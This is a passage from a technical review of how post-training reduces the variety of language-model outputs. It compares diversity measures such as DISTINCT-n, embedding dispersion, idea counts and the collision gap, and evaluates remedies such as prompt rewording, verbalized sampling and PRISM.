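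Karouzos and colleagues also compared the structure of the programs, which does not require a text encoder. They broke each correct MBPP program into small pieces of syntax and measured the fraction of pieces that two programs did not share. The average fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.59 for the final Think model, so the correct programs did become more alike.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) takes a similar approach, counting diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Models trained on preferences varied less in wording and syntax but, according to Karouzos and colleagues' summary of the paper, retained more diversity among high-quality outputs. This does not contradict the Olmo 3 results, because a base model that rarely produces good answers can have few different ones in a fixed number of attempts, even if those few are unlike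 one another.

The loss of variety also affects majority voting, which keeps the most common of the 16 answers. On GSM8K, voting raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the final Think model's by only 0.4 points. Most of that difference arises because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. A fairer comparison is between two models that both scored about 49% on MATH-Algebra, where voting added 15 points for an RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model with its reasoning suppressed.

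Voting helps when the wrong answers differ from one another, because their votes are then split. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger gain to more varied correct answers, but that can't be the direct reason, because all correct solutions to a problem give the same final answer and so count as votes for it.

### Larger models

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani et al., 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion. Each model wrote stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another language model then labeled eight features of each story, such as genre, location and main character, with one word each. The diversity score is the entropy of these labels, averaged over the eight features.

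Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but larger post-trained models wrote less varied ones. The benchmark NoveltyBench had already found this decline. Springer and colleagues found that the decline mostly persisted when they asked a model to brainstorm first or to write several different stories at once. The exception was Llama models writing several stories at once, whose variety stayed roughly constant across sizes. With either request, post-trained models still wrote less varied stories than base models.

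The proposed explanation is that larger models match their fine-tuning data more closely, including its lack of variety. Springer and colleagues trained their own models and found that the better a model predicted held-out fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories were. Fine-tuning on more examples also reduced variety.

But their own models do not show a steady decline with size. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models with 0.6, 1 and 2.5 billion parameters had entropies of 6.86, 6.64 and 6.88, down from 8.24, 8.47 and 8.56 for the corresponding base models. The two larger models lost more entropy but ended at about the same level as the smallest. The evidence for a decline therefore comes from the released models, whose developers may have post-trained different sizes in different ways. Even so, a study that compares post-training methods should use models of the same size.

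### Newer models

Qiu and colleagues compared models released from 2024 to 2026 and found that newer models repeated themselves more but, on most measures, differed more from one another. The embedding distance between answers from different models fell by 10%, which looks like convergence, but matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same encoder showed a 9.6% increase in distance.

The fall in embedding distance may not be convergence at all. On unit-length embeddings, the average cosine distance between the answers of two models is

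distance between models = (dispersion of A + dispersion of B) / 2 + (squared distance between their centroids) / 2

This distance falls when each model's outputs become more similar to one another, even if the centroids don't move. For example, if the centroids stay 0.2 apart and both dispersions fall from 0.20 to 0.10, this distance falls from 0.22 to 0.12. Claims of convergence should therefore use the distance between centroids.

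The same problem affects their results on training stages. They compared published checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 on 263 prompts. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers was 0.252 after fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, the mean pairwise distance among answers from the Instruct version of Olmo 3 fell from 0.19 after fine-tuning to 0.12 after DPO. This drop of 0.07 is nearly as large as the 0.08 drop in distance between the two models' answers over the same stage. The encoders and prompts differ, so the comparison is rough, but greater repetition within each model could explain most of the apparent convergence.

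By the end of training, however, the two models had grown further apart in how often they used headings and stock opening and closing phrases. Both come from the Allen Institute, so they may have more in common than models from competing companies.

The trend from 2024 to 2026 also does not show that newer training methods cause more repetition. Model sizes and designs changed between releases, and Qiu and colleagues call their results descriptive for that reason.

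### Proposed causes

#### Narrow demonstration data

Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains a model to reproduce the distribution of those demonstrations. If they cover only a few kinds of answer, the model should learn to give only those kinds.

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned models with 2.5 billion parameters on sets of about 200,000 simple stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. The models trained on more topics wrote about more topics. A second test, which varied the number of author personas in the data (8, 12 or 23), gave the same kind of result. Since the amount of data stayed the same, these results are good evidence that narrow demonstrations cause narrow outputs.

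The Olmo 3 results fit this explanation. Variety collapsed after fine-tuning on examples from two models, then partly recovered after fine-tuning on examples from more sources. This evidence is weaker because the second set of examples also left out reasoning traces and added new kinds of tasks.

#### Annotators' taste for the typical

People who compare two good answers may prefer the more familiar one. Training on their choices would then favor common answers over rare ones of equal quality.

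Human raters' taste for the typical can't explain the loss during fine-tuning, which happens before any training on comparisons. It also can't have acted directly on Olmo 3 during DPO, because the preference pairs came from language models, not human raters. It could still have had an indirect effect, since people's ratings had shaped some of those models. Kirk and colleagues' test, in which they selected the summary with the highest reward, counts against this explanation for the loss of variety across prompts. They did not report the same test for variety within prompts, where a taste for the typical would matter most.

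#### The training objective

Reinforcement learning often maximizes the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best possible solution gives each answer the probability

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Under this objective, answers with equal rewards keep their relative shares, but small differences in reward change those shares greatly. Suppose "river" and "thief" start out equally likely, and the reward for "river" is 0.1 higher. With β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, the odds of "river" rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and its share rises from 50% to 88%. If the reward is 0.5 higher, the share rises to 99.995%.

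The same formula shows how a taste for the typical would work. Suppose annotators add α times the logarithm of an answer's old probability to its reward. Then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β)

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. If α equals β, an 80% share for "river" rises to 94%, as it does at temperature 0.5. The most common answer in the starting model becomes dominant, which fits Fortier and colleagues' view that post-training brings out existing preferences.

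If training reached this solution, a larger β would keep the model closer to its more varied starting point. But when Kirk and colleagues increased β, both within-prompt diversity and performance fell. So the formula does not fully describe their training, and strengthening the penalty is not a reliable way to preserve variety.

The Olmo 3 models had no such penalty during reinforcement learning. Variety rose slightly in Think but fell slightly in Instruct, so the effect seems to depend on the starting model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that removing the penalty lets a collapsed model rediscover answers it had stopped giving. They did not train a version with the penalty, so their results can't confirm this.

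A test that separates the effect of the objective from the effect of the data would start every run from the same checkpoint, keep the prompts and rewards fixed, and change only the penalty. Comparing the Olmo 3 routes cannot separate these effects, because the routes differ in their starting points and training data.

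## When the two measures disagree

A group of outputs can have any of four combinations of high or low DISTINCT-2 and high or low centroid dispersion. The examples in the table are answers to a request for something to do at the weekend. Their DISTINCT-2 values are exact, while their dispersions are what an encoder trained on meaning should give.

| DISTINCT-2 | Dispersion | Usual meaning | Example | Check |
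|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (1.0) | High | Real variety, or incoherent text | "learn to throw pots", "visit your grandmother", "play chess online", "repaint the kitchen" | Discard answers that make no sense, then count the ideas in the rest |
| High (1.0) | Low | Paraphrases of one idea | "go hiking nearby", "take a long walk outdoors", "explore some local trails", "wander through the hills" | Count the ideas |
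| Low (0.40) | High | A fixed template with different contents | "this weekend you could try pottery", then the same with "chess", "skydiving" and "baking" | Delete the shared words and score what remains |
| Low (0.33) | Low | Near-copies | "go for a hike" three times, "go for a walk" once | Find the share of the most common answer |

"High" and "low" are relative to a baseline for the same prompt and answer length. Four identical answers with no repeated bigram score 0.25, so 0.40 and 0.33 are both near the bottom of the scale.

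The checks are necessary because every row has a second explanation. Low DISTINCT-2 with high dispersion can also come from loops inside single answers, as probably happened in the Olmo 3 base model's stories. Scoring each answer separately will reveal the loops. If the answers share a template, deleting it shows how much the remaining text varies. Deleting "this weekend you could try" leaves four different activities, with a DISTINCT-1 of 1.0. Deleting "go for a" from the last row leaves three hikes and a walk, with a DISTINCT-1 of 0.5.

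High DISTINCT-2 with low dispersion may only mean that the prompt is narrow, since different ideas under one prompt often have a cosine above 0.7. When both are low, the answers may still differ in the one word that matters. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, asked GPT-4o to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. The five answers they print give 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13 in nearly the same sentence, so an encoder would probably place them close together even though they contain four different numbers. For requests like this, it is better to extract the number and ignore the rest.

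### How well the measures match human judgment

Tevet and Berant ran the original test of these measures. They varied something that controls diversity, then checked whether each measure ranked the resulting sets of outputs in the right order.

In the temperature test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. The tasks were to end a short story, reply to a Reddit comment and complete a three-word opening. In the content test, crowdworkers wrote five responses that differed as much as possible, then picked one and rephrased it five times. This gave 100 sets of each kind per task. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with temperature in the first test and with the kind of set in the second.

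| Measure | Temperature: endings | Temperature: replies | Temperature: openings | Content: endings | Content: replies | Content: openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISTINCT-n (average of n = 1 to 5) | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

The embedding measure is equivalent to the mean pairwise distance, with an encoder called Sentence-BERT, so centroid dispersion would get the same correlations.

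DISTINCT-n tracked temperature better than human raters did. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes wording. In one of their examples, a story about a fire next door, nearly all the endings at temperature 0.25 are "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings include "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was", which adds new bigrams but no new event.

The order reverses on the content test, where embeddings did better than DISTINCT-n. With the best possible cut-off, DISTINCT-n put 67% to 77% of the sets in the right class, compared with 79% to 90% for embeddings and 81% to 95% for people. One reason DISTINCT-n still did better than chance is that people who make different points also tend to use different words.

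To keep wording from helping in this way, Tevet and Berant collected 6,000 sets and selected about half of them so that DISTINCT-n could no longer separate the two kinds. On this subset, the embedding correlations fell from 0.75 to 0.63 for endings, from 0.68 to 0.53 for replies and from 0.80 to 0.73 for openings. The correlation for DISTINCT-n fell to zero because of how the sets were selected, so that drop is not evidence about the metric's quality.

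The content test is also easy, because it compares groups of answers that contain five ideas with groups that contain only one. A collapsed model more often produces 45 answers with the same idea and five with other ideas, and a measure that passes this test may still rank such groups badly.

Human ratings also have faults. In a pilot, raters gave low diversity scores to sets that were varied but badly written, so in the main study they rated quality first and were then told to ignore it when rating diversity. Raters also struggled to separate wording from content. Writers were told to vary the wording in both kinds of set, yet raters' scores for variety of wording alone still had a correlation of 0.56 with variety of content.

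### A newer test with labels from a model

Zhang, Peng and Bollegala tested twelve diversity measures on sentences written by newer models. The main task was to write four sentences that each use a few given words, such as "dog", "park" and "couple". Some sets contained sensible sentences, in some cases with added paraphrases, while others contained sentences that the researchers had shuffled or made nonsensical.

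GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and a measure was right about a pair of sets if it preferred the one with the higher rating. Guessing would give 50%. These are the results for sentences by GPT-4 Turbo:

| Measure | Sensible sets | Corrupted sets |
|---|---|---|
| DISTINCT-4 | 62% | 66% |
| Self-BLEU on trigrams | 74% | 28% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 72% | 81% |
| Chamfer Distance | 80% | 81% |

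Zhang, Peng and Bollegala recommend measures of content over measures of form. The results support this for DISTINCT-4, which did worse than the mean pairwise distance on both kinds of set. For self-BLEU, only the results on corrupted sets support it, since self-BLEU did about as well as the mean pairwise distance on sensible sentences. The gap also varied by task. On explanations of why a statement makes no sense, the mean pairwise distance was right 76% of the time and DISTINCT-4 74%.

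The labels are the weak point. Five trained annotators judged 70 pairs of sets and agreed with GPT-4o 81% of the time on average. Those pairs contained only sensible sentences, so nobody checked GPT-4o's labels for the corrupted ones. GPT-4o was also instructed not to count nonsense as diverse. That instruction is reasonable, but it means the right-hand column shows how well each measure matches the instruction rather than human judgment.

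GPT-4o was also sensitive to the order of the sets. When asked to choose the more diverse one, it picked the second set 87% of the time, even after random swaps, so the study used separate ratings.

Even the annotators agreed only moderately with one another, with a kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On sensible sets, the kappa between GPT-4o and the measures was 0.17 for DISTINCT-4, 0.33 for the mean pairwise distance and 0.49 for the best version of the Vendi score. No measure can match human judgment much more closely than people match each other, so there may be little room to improve on that version of the Vendi score.

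*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared a model trained for diversity with a baseline on 18 prompts. People and a language-model judge both rated the trained model more diverse on nearly every prompt, and the paper calls their scores "highly correlated". However, the correlation across the 18 published pairs of scores is only 0.41. The judge's scores showed which model was more diverse overall, but they were a poor guide to which prompts had the largest difference.

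### Counting ideas

When DISTINCT-n and centroid dispersion disagree, counting the distinct ideas among the answers can resolve the conflict. NoveltyBench does this with a trained classifier. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. By this rule, a story retold with the same plot and new character names does not count as different.

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues labeled 1,100 pairs of model outputs by this rule and used 1,000 of them to fine-tune a small language model as the classifier. It then sorts ten answers to a prompt as follows:

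1. The first answer starts a class.
2. The program compares each later answer with one random member of every existing class.
3. The answer joins the first class that the classifier accepts as equivalent. If there is none, it starts a new class.

The score is the number of classes. The paper calls it "distinct" with a subscript k, but it has nothing to do with DISTINCT-n.

The benchmark has 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT and 100 that the researchers wrote. In tests of 20 models that are now old, GPT-4o averaged 2.9 different answers out of ten and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.8. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had the highest average at 6.7. On a second score that also counts quality, Llama 3.2 1B got 2.8 out of 10, below GPT-4o's 3.3. A high count of different answers therefore needs the same quality check as a high dispersion.

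Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts themselves. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. All five of the GPT-4o answers in the paper recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, in different wording. A group of answers like GPT-4o's belongs in the paraphrase row of the table, and counting the different cars named is enough to show this.

The classifier makes mistakes. On a set of 100 pairs its AUC was 0.81, compared with a median of 0.73 for plain cosine on Schaeffer and colleagues' prompts. The paper gives its accuracy as 79% in one place and 71% in another. Mistakes can raise or lower the count. If the classifier misjudged 20% of all pairs, independently each time, ten equivalent answers would form 2.0 classes on average instead of 1, and ten different answers would form 5.5 instead of 10. The published averages run from 1.8 to 6.7, outside the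 range of 2.0 to 5.5, so the real mistakes must distort the count less than this. They are probably rarer for near-copies, which are easy to recognize. Still, such errors shrink the differences between models, and a count of 3 out of 10 is only an estimate of the number of ideas.

### How finely to divide ideas

Any count also depends on which answers are treated as the same idea. When Zhang, Diddee and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name a gray filly, the answers included "Silver Mist", "Silvermist", "Luna Cascade" and "Luna Mist". These could be counted as four names, as three if "Silver Mist" and "Silvermist" are treated as the same name, or as two themes.

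Researchers also disagree about which differences matter. NoveltyBench does not count new character names as a difference, while *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* rewards a model for them, because repeated names are one of the faults the paper tries to correct. A model could therefore improve by one definition but not by the other.

Schaeffer and colleagues provide the most detailed example. Claude Fable 5 sorted their 750 metaphors about time by reading them in batches and adding a label whenever it met a new comparison. It could not merge labels while reading, but five merges afterwards, such as "scroll" into "book", reduced the 42 labels to 37. It also recorded each answer's claim about time, such as that no moment can be kept.

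The number of ideas depends on which of these labels one counts. Among the 617 answers with a single metaphor, the metaphors are as varied as 1.9 equally common ones would be. But the river answers alone contain 49 different assertions about time, which are as varied as about 15 equally common ones would be. Someone who wants a new image would call this group collapsed, but someone who wants a new thought about time might not.

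Splitting the largest category has a particularly strong effect. "River" accounts for 85.1% of the single-metaphor answers. If a stricter reader divided those evenly into three kinds of river, the effective number of ideas would rise from 1.86 to

1.86 × 3^0.851 = 4.7

Merging small categories changes the share of the most common idea much less. Adding "ocean", "tide" and "glacier" to "river" raises its share from 85.1% to only 86.2%. This share is therefore steadier than the number of ideas, unless someone splits the leading category.

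A few unusual answers can also greatly inflate the count. In the 2,150 metaphors from the original Hivemind study, the effective number of comparisons was 7.1. One model had written long lists of possible metaphors, and removing its 50 answers lowered the number to 2.05.

Labels from a language model need to be checked against something outside the model. Schaeffer and colleagues had another instance of the same model label 100 answers without seeing the existing labels. After they matched synonyms, the main comparison it identified in each answer was always among that answer's original labels. The labeling is therefore consistent, but people might divide the answers differently. Readers can at least inspect a label such as "river" and reject it, which they cannot do with a cosine of 0.8.

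Embeddings can also change without a clear change in the idea count. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded their prompts to ask for originality, the embeddings spread out, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance. The count was also uncertain because the labeler could not classify around 40% of the answers, up from 20% before the rewording.

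The safest way to compare two models is to write down the rule for what counts as one idea, mix the models' answers, and label them without seeing which model wrote each one. Any error in the rule then affects both models similarly.

### Scoring diversity with a base model's probabilities

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) proposes a measure that needs neither an encoder nor labels. A base model processes the answers in a group one after another. If the answers are similar, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict.

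The unit is bits per byte, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The score, called Decan, has two parts:

- a is the cost of the last answer after the model has read all the others, averaged over many random orders.
- C is 2^(−h), where h is the average cost of an answer that the model reads on its own. C is small for gibberish.

Decan = C × a

Suppose each of ten answers takes 1 bit per byte to encode on its own, so C is 0.5. Given the other nine, the last answer might still take 0.9 bits per byte if the answers are unrelated, for a score of 0.45, but only 0.1 if they are near-copies, for a score of 0.05. Random characters might take 6 bits per byte in any order, but C is then so small that the score is only 6 × 2^(−6) = 0.09.

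Two groups of completely unrelated answers can get different scores because one is written in more predictable prose. When no answer helps predict another, a equals h and the score is h × 2^(−h). This is 0.41 when h is 0.65 and 0.53 when h is 1.44, both within the normal range for the texts in the study.

Khoriaty and colleagues used a base model with 3 billion parameters to test the measure on the 6,000 sets that Tevet and Berant collected. The table shows the share of sets that the best cut-off classified correctly.

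| Measure | Endings | Replies | Openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decan | 72% | 72% | 85% |
| Embedding similarity | 87% | 83% | 90% |
| DISTINCT-n | 74% | 74% | 75% |

Decan came fairly close to embeddings on openings, but did slightly worse than DISTINCT-n on the other two tasks. It beat DISTINCT-n on the subset where wording gives no help, though embeddings were still ahead. A base model with 30 billion parameters did not close the gap. These results may overstate Decan's performance, because Khoriaty and colleagues chose the formula after seeing how several candidates performed on this benchmark.

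The benchmark puts Decan at a disadvantage in another way. The crowdworkers often chose a dramatic response to rephrase. Dramatic text is harder to predict, so the repetitive sets started with a higher surprisal per byte.

In an artificial test with the 3-billion-parameter model, ten coherent answers of three kinds scored 0.19, while a scrambled group scored 0.29. The model had learned the three kinds from the earlier answers, so the last answer was easy to predict. The score therefore depends on the number of answers, and only groups of the same size can be compared.

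The formula was already set when Khoriaty and colleagues applied it to four training stages of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. They drew ten answers to each of 150 prompts and cut them to equal length. The average score fell from 0.48 for the base model to 0.33 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.29 after preference tuning and 0.28 after reinforcement learning. They used chat templates for every model except the base model, which received plain text, so the templates may explain part of the first drop.

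EAD and embedding similarity showed the same loss on these answers, which makes the result more credible but doesn't show whether Decan can resolve a disagreement between them. It probably can't by itself, because paraphrases and templates both make later answers easier to predict. A low Decan score is therefore compatible with either of the mixed rows in the table.

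## Judging whether a remedy restored diversity

A higher diversity score does not prove that a remedy worked, because nonsense can also raise the score. Showing that a remedy restored diversity requires a target to match, such as the spread of human answers or of the base model's answers. For example, a model represents voters poorly if it gives every political opinion equally often or always gives the same one.

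### The collision gap

Skobelev and colleagues measure how far a model is from its target with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

C = p₁² + p₂² + …

Suppose 50% of people compare time to a river, 30% to a thief and 20% to a weaver. Their collision probability is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. A model that answers "river" 80% of the time and "thief" 20% has a collision probability of 0.68. The collision gap is the model's value minus the human value, which here is 0.30. A positive gap means mode collapse, and a negative gap means over-dispersion. A second model that chooses evenly among ten metaphors has a collision probability of 0.10 and a gap of −0.28. Ranking the models by diversity alone would favor the second, even though it is almost as far from the human level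 as the first.

Long answers almost never match exactly, so Skobelev and colleagues also allow exact matching to be replaced with a similarity score between 0 and 1. With cosine similarity, the collision probability becomes the average cosine between different answers. The gap is then the human mean pairwise distance minus the model's, so a study that has already computed both distances needs no new measure.

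The gap can be zero even when the model's distribution of answers differs from people's. A model that outputs "river" 20% of the time, "thief" 30% and "weaver" 50% has the same collision probability as the people in the example. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, measures the mismatch. Here it is (0.3 + 0 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.3.

### Fine-tuning on answers from the target population

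Skobelev and colleagues asked whether ordinary fine-tuning on human answers closes the gap. Their theory splits the expected gap into three parts. Two, the variation between training runs and the square of the average error, can only push toward collapse. The third is negative when the model gives too little probability to the answers most common in the target, and it can outweigh the other two. They trained 20,000 small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities and found gaps in both directions.

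They also proved that the size of the gap is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model. A divergence of 0.01 guarantees a gap of at most 0.1. The guarantee is of little use for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, a 200-token answer has a divergence of 2, so the bound is 1.41, which is larger than any possible gap.

The main test used three opinion surveys: the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, both from the United States, and part of the World Values Survey, covering 22 countries. Each prompt described a person by characteristics such as age, sex and education, then asked for the letter of one answer option. The human figures came from groups of at least 60 respondents who shared those characteristics and answered the same question. A second test used solutions to programming problems. The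 table shows the median ratio of the model's collision probability to the human one; a ratio of 1 means the two are equal. The survey columns give the range across the three surveys.

| Model | Surveys: before | Surveys: after | Programs: before | Programs: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.05–2.42 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28–2.92 | 1.01 | 1.64 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99–1.10 | 0.99–1.02 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
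| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61–2.02 | 1.00–1.01 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The "after" columns use all the training data, which for the surveys meant 1.5 to 4.7 million answers. But about 3,000 answers were enough to bring every survey median within 10% of the human level. Smaller sets could move a model further from the human level. Qwen3.5 2B started almost exactly at that level on the General Social Survey, and early fine-tuning raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back.

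The median total variation distance also fell, from between 0.32 and 0.76 to between 0.06 and 0.11, so the median ratio of 1 does not hide a mixture of collapsed and over-dispersed answers. Median ratios were similar, at 1.03 to 1.08, for respondents whose answers were not used in training or validation.

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model how varied people's answers are, but only for questions like these. Skobelev and colleagues held out respondents rather than questions, so the models had trained on the test questions. The answers were single letters, and nobody has shown that 3,000 examples would do the same for stories or advice.

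The evidence of over-dispersion in the programs is weaker. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem, and the similarity of two programs depended on how many edits it takes to turn one syntax tree into the other. The human programs had all passed the problem's tests, but the models' programs only had to be valid Python. Before fine-tuning, 43% of the smaller Qwen model's programs and 14% of the larger one's were valid. Some of the models' extra variety may therefore have come from incorrect programs. The human set also included several revisions by the same person, which makes people look more repetitive than they are.

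### Rewording the request

For most open questions nobody has thousands of human answers, but anyone can reword a prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues compared "Write a metaphor about" a topic with five alternatives, which they fixed in advance:

- a request for a "creative" metaphor
- a request for an original, memorable metaphor that avoids clichés
- a request to draw on an unexpected domain, with "bonus points" for creativity
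- an instruction to write as a poet known for startling imagery
- an instruction to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce, then take a different approach

Fifteen models gave 50 answers to each version for each of twelve topics. On average, all five versions raised centroid dispersion, both within models and with the models pooled. The poet instruction had the largest effect:

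| Measure | Plain request | Poet instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within models | 17.4 | 28.9 |
| Effective rank, models pooled | 43.7 | 120.2 |
| Centroid dispersion, models pooled | 0.341 | 0.443 |
| Share of answers with the most common idea | 39% | 18% |
| Effective number of ideas | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Effective rank does not measure the amount of spread, so the 30% rise in dispersion is better evidence that the answers moved apart. Length does not explain the rise, since the poet answers were about 26% shorter than the plain ones. However, the models did not clearly move away from one another, since the spread of their centroids, after the centroids were rescaled to unit length, rose under only one of the five versions.

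The rise in the number of ideas was not statistically significant, but the count could easily have missed a real gain. It included only ideas shared by at least ten of 100 labeled answers, so many more of the reworded answers than the plain ones went unclassified. The effective number of ideas would have risen from about 8 to about 20 if every unclassified answer had its own idea, but would have hardly changed if those answers were odd versions of the common ideas. The larger unclassified share also accounts for part of the fall in the most common idea's share, which fell from 48% to 34% among classifiable answers.

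Schaeffer and colleagues did not measure quality, so the reworded prompts may have produced stranger metaphors instead of better ones. They also argue that nobody has shown that min-p sampling, the only inference-time remedy in the Artificial Hivemind study, increases diversity, so its failure there is not evidence about whether other remedies work.

Karouzos and colleagues hold that changes at inference alone cannot repair collapse. The rewording result doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the two studies tested different things. In their test without reasoning, Karouzos and colleagues kept the request the same and compared diversity with the base model's. Schaeffer and colleagues changed the request and compared the answers only with those to the plain version, so they can't say how much of the original loss they recovered.

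Springer and colleagues tried requests such as asking the model to brainstorm first, but these did not close the gap to the base model. Prompting can therefore reduce collapse, but there is no good evidence that prompting eliminates it.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, have the model write five answers at once and state a probability for each. They argue that a post-trained model gives the most typical response to whatever the user requests. Such a model would repeat the same joke when asked for one joke about coffee, but would give five different jokes when asked for five, because a typical list of jokes has no repeats.

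The test covered poems, stories and jokes, with each model giving 30 answers per prompt. The table gives the mean pairwise distance, multiplied by 100 and averaged over models.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

The method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer. But asking for a plain list accounts for 59% to 89% of that gain, so the probabilities matter less than the total gain implies.

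A list could also raise the score without making separate requests more varied, because the earlier answers are in the model's context and it can avoid repeating them. But only 60 of the 435 pairs in a group of 30 come from the same list. If answers from different lists had stayed as similar as ordinary poems, pairs within a list would have needed an average distance of about 0.88 to produce the score of 21.9. That is close to the distance between answers to unrelated prompts under the same encoder, so answers from different lists must have moved apart as well.

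In human ratings, adding probabilities to the list accounted for most of the rise in diversity on two of the three tasks. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), stories scored 2.74 for single answers, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for lists with probabilities. Poems scored 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. For jokes, nearly all of the rise came from the list. The paper's 25.7% improvement in human evaluation refers to these diversity ratings, not to quality.

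*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that lists with probabilities had no consistent advantage over plain lists on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain list had a coverage score of 92.8%, and the list with probabilities had 87.2%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the plain list had 92.4%, and the list with probabilities had 93.8%. A plain list is thus the right comparison for any method of this kind.

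Zhang and colleagues also compared the method with a base model, using poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The base model's diversity score was 45.4. After preference training, single answers had 24% of that diversity and answers with probabilities had 67%, so the method recovered a little over half of the loss.

The basic method lowered LLM-judged quality by 4.3 points out of 100 for two smaller models and by 2.7 for two larger ones. A version that made the model reason first had almost no effect on quality in the smaller models and raised it by 1.6 points in the larger ones, while increasing diversity further.

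### Training a model to give varied answers

Fine-tuning normally shows a model one answer to each prompt. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show it several different ones and teach it to choose among them:

1. Several models write candidate answers to each training prompt.
2. A program sorts the candidates into clusters by meaning and selects a few that cover as many clusters as possible.
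3. During training, the program adds random noise to the embeddings of special tokens in the prompt. The same prompt appears with different noise and different answers.
4. When a user sends a request, the program adds new noise each time, which steers the model toward a different answer.

They tested this on 100 story prompts and 100 book openings, with 30 texts per prompt. Diversity is again the mean pairwise distance times 100, and LLM judges scored quality out of 100. These are the results on the story prompts:

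| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: diversity | Qwen2.5 7B: quality | Llama 3.1 8B: diversity | Llama 3.1 8B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30.9 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 41.7 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| PRISM without noise | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

PRISM was about as diverse as the prompting method and scored 8 to 9 points higher on quality. Diversity scores alone would not have shown this difference.

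The version without noise, which relied only on varied training answers, achieved nearly 90% of the rise in diversity over ordinary fine-tuning for both models. This supports the view that narrow demonstrations cause narrow outputs. The noise mainly improved quality, and it helped only when the model had trained with it. Adding noise to an ordinary fine-tuned model raised diversity but lowered quality by 3 to 6 points.

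Xu and colleagues treat higher diversity as better and do not compare the result with human stories. The story prompts come from Reddit, where people had posted stories in response, so the comparison was possible. Without it, readers cannot tell whether a score of 41 is still too low or already too high.

Springer and colleagues use the base model's diversity as the target. They begin each pretraining document with a short description of its topic, entities and other content. During post-training, the model learns to write a good answer that fits a given description, but this training does not directly change how it chooses descriptions. When a user sends a request, the model first writes a description and then an answer. On stories, the method closed about 85% of the diversity gap between a post-trained 2.5-billion-parameter model and its base model. The main drawback is that the method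 starts in pretraining, so developers cannot simply apply it to an existing model.

### When nonsense raises the score

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk to one another without a set topic. They embedded each conversation in blocks of ten rounds, then measured how far it moved from its starting point and how far apart separate conversations were. They tried thirteen kinds of remedy, usually with three conversations of 200 rounds for each condition.

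Only one remedy, reinforcement learning that rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for diversity, significantly increased the distance between conversations. When Kong and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that each conversation had degenerated into repetitive and often meaningless sequences. These sequences differed between conversations, which increased the distance between the conversations' embeddings.

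Counting words would have exposed the problem, because the model's vocabulary soon stopped growing. The same failure could occur in a group of fifty answers. If each answer repeated its own invented word 100 times, centroid dispersion might be high, but DISTINCT-2 would be about 0.01 (50 distinct bigrams out of 4,950).

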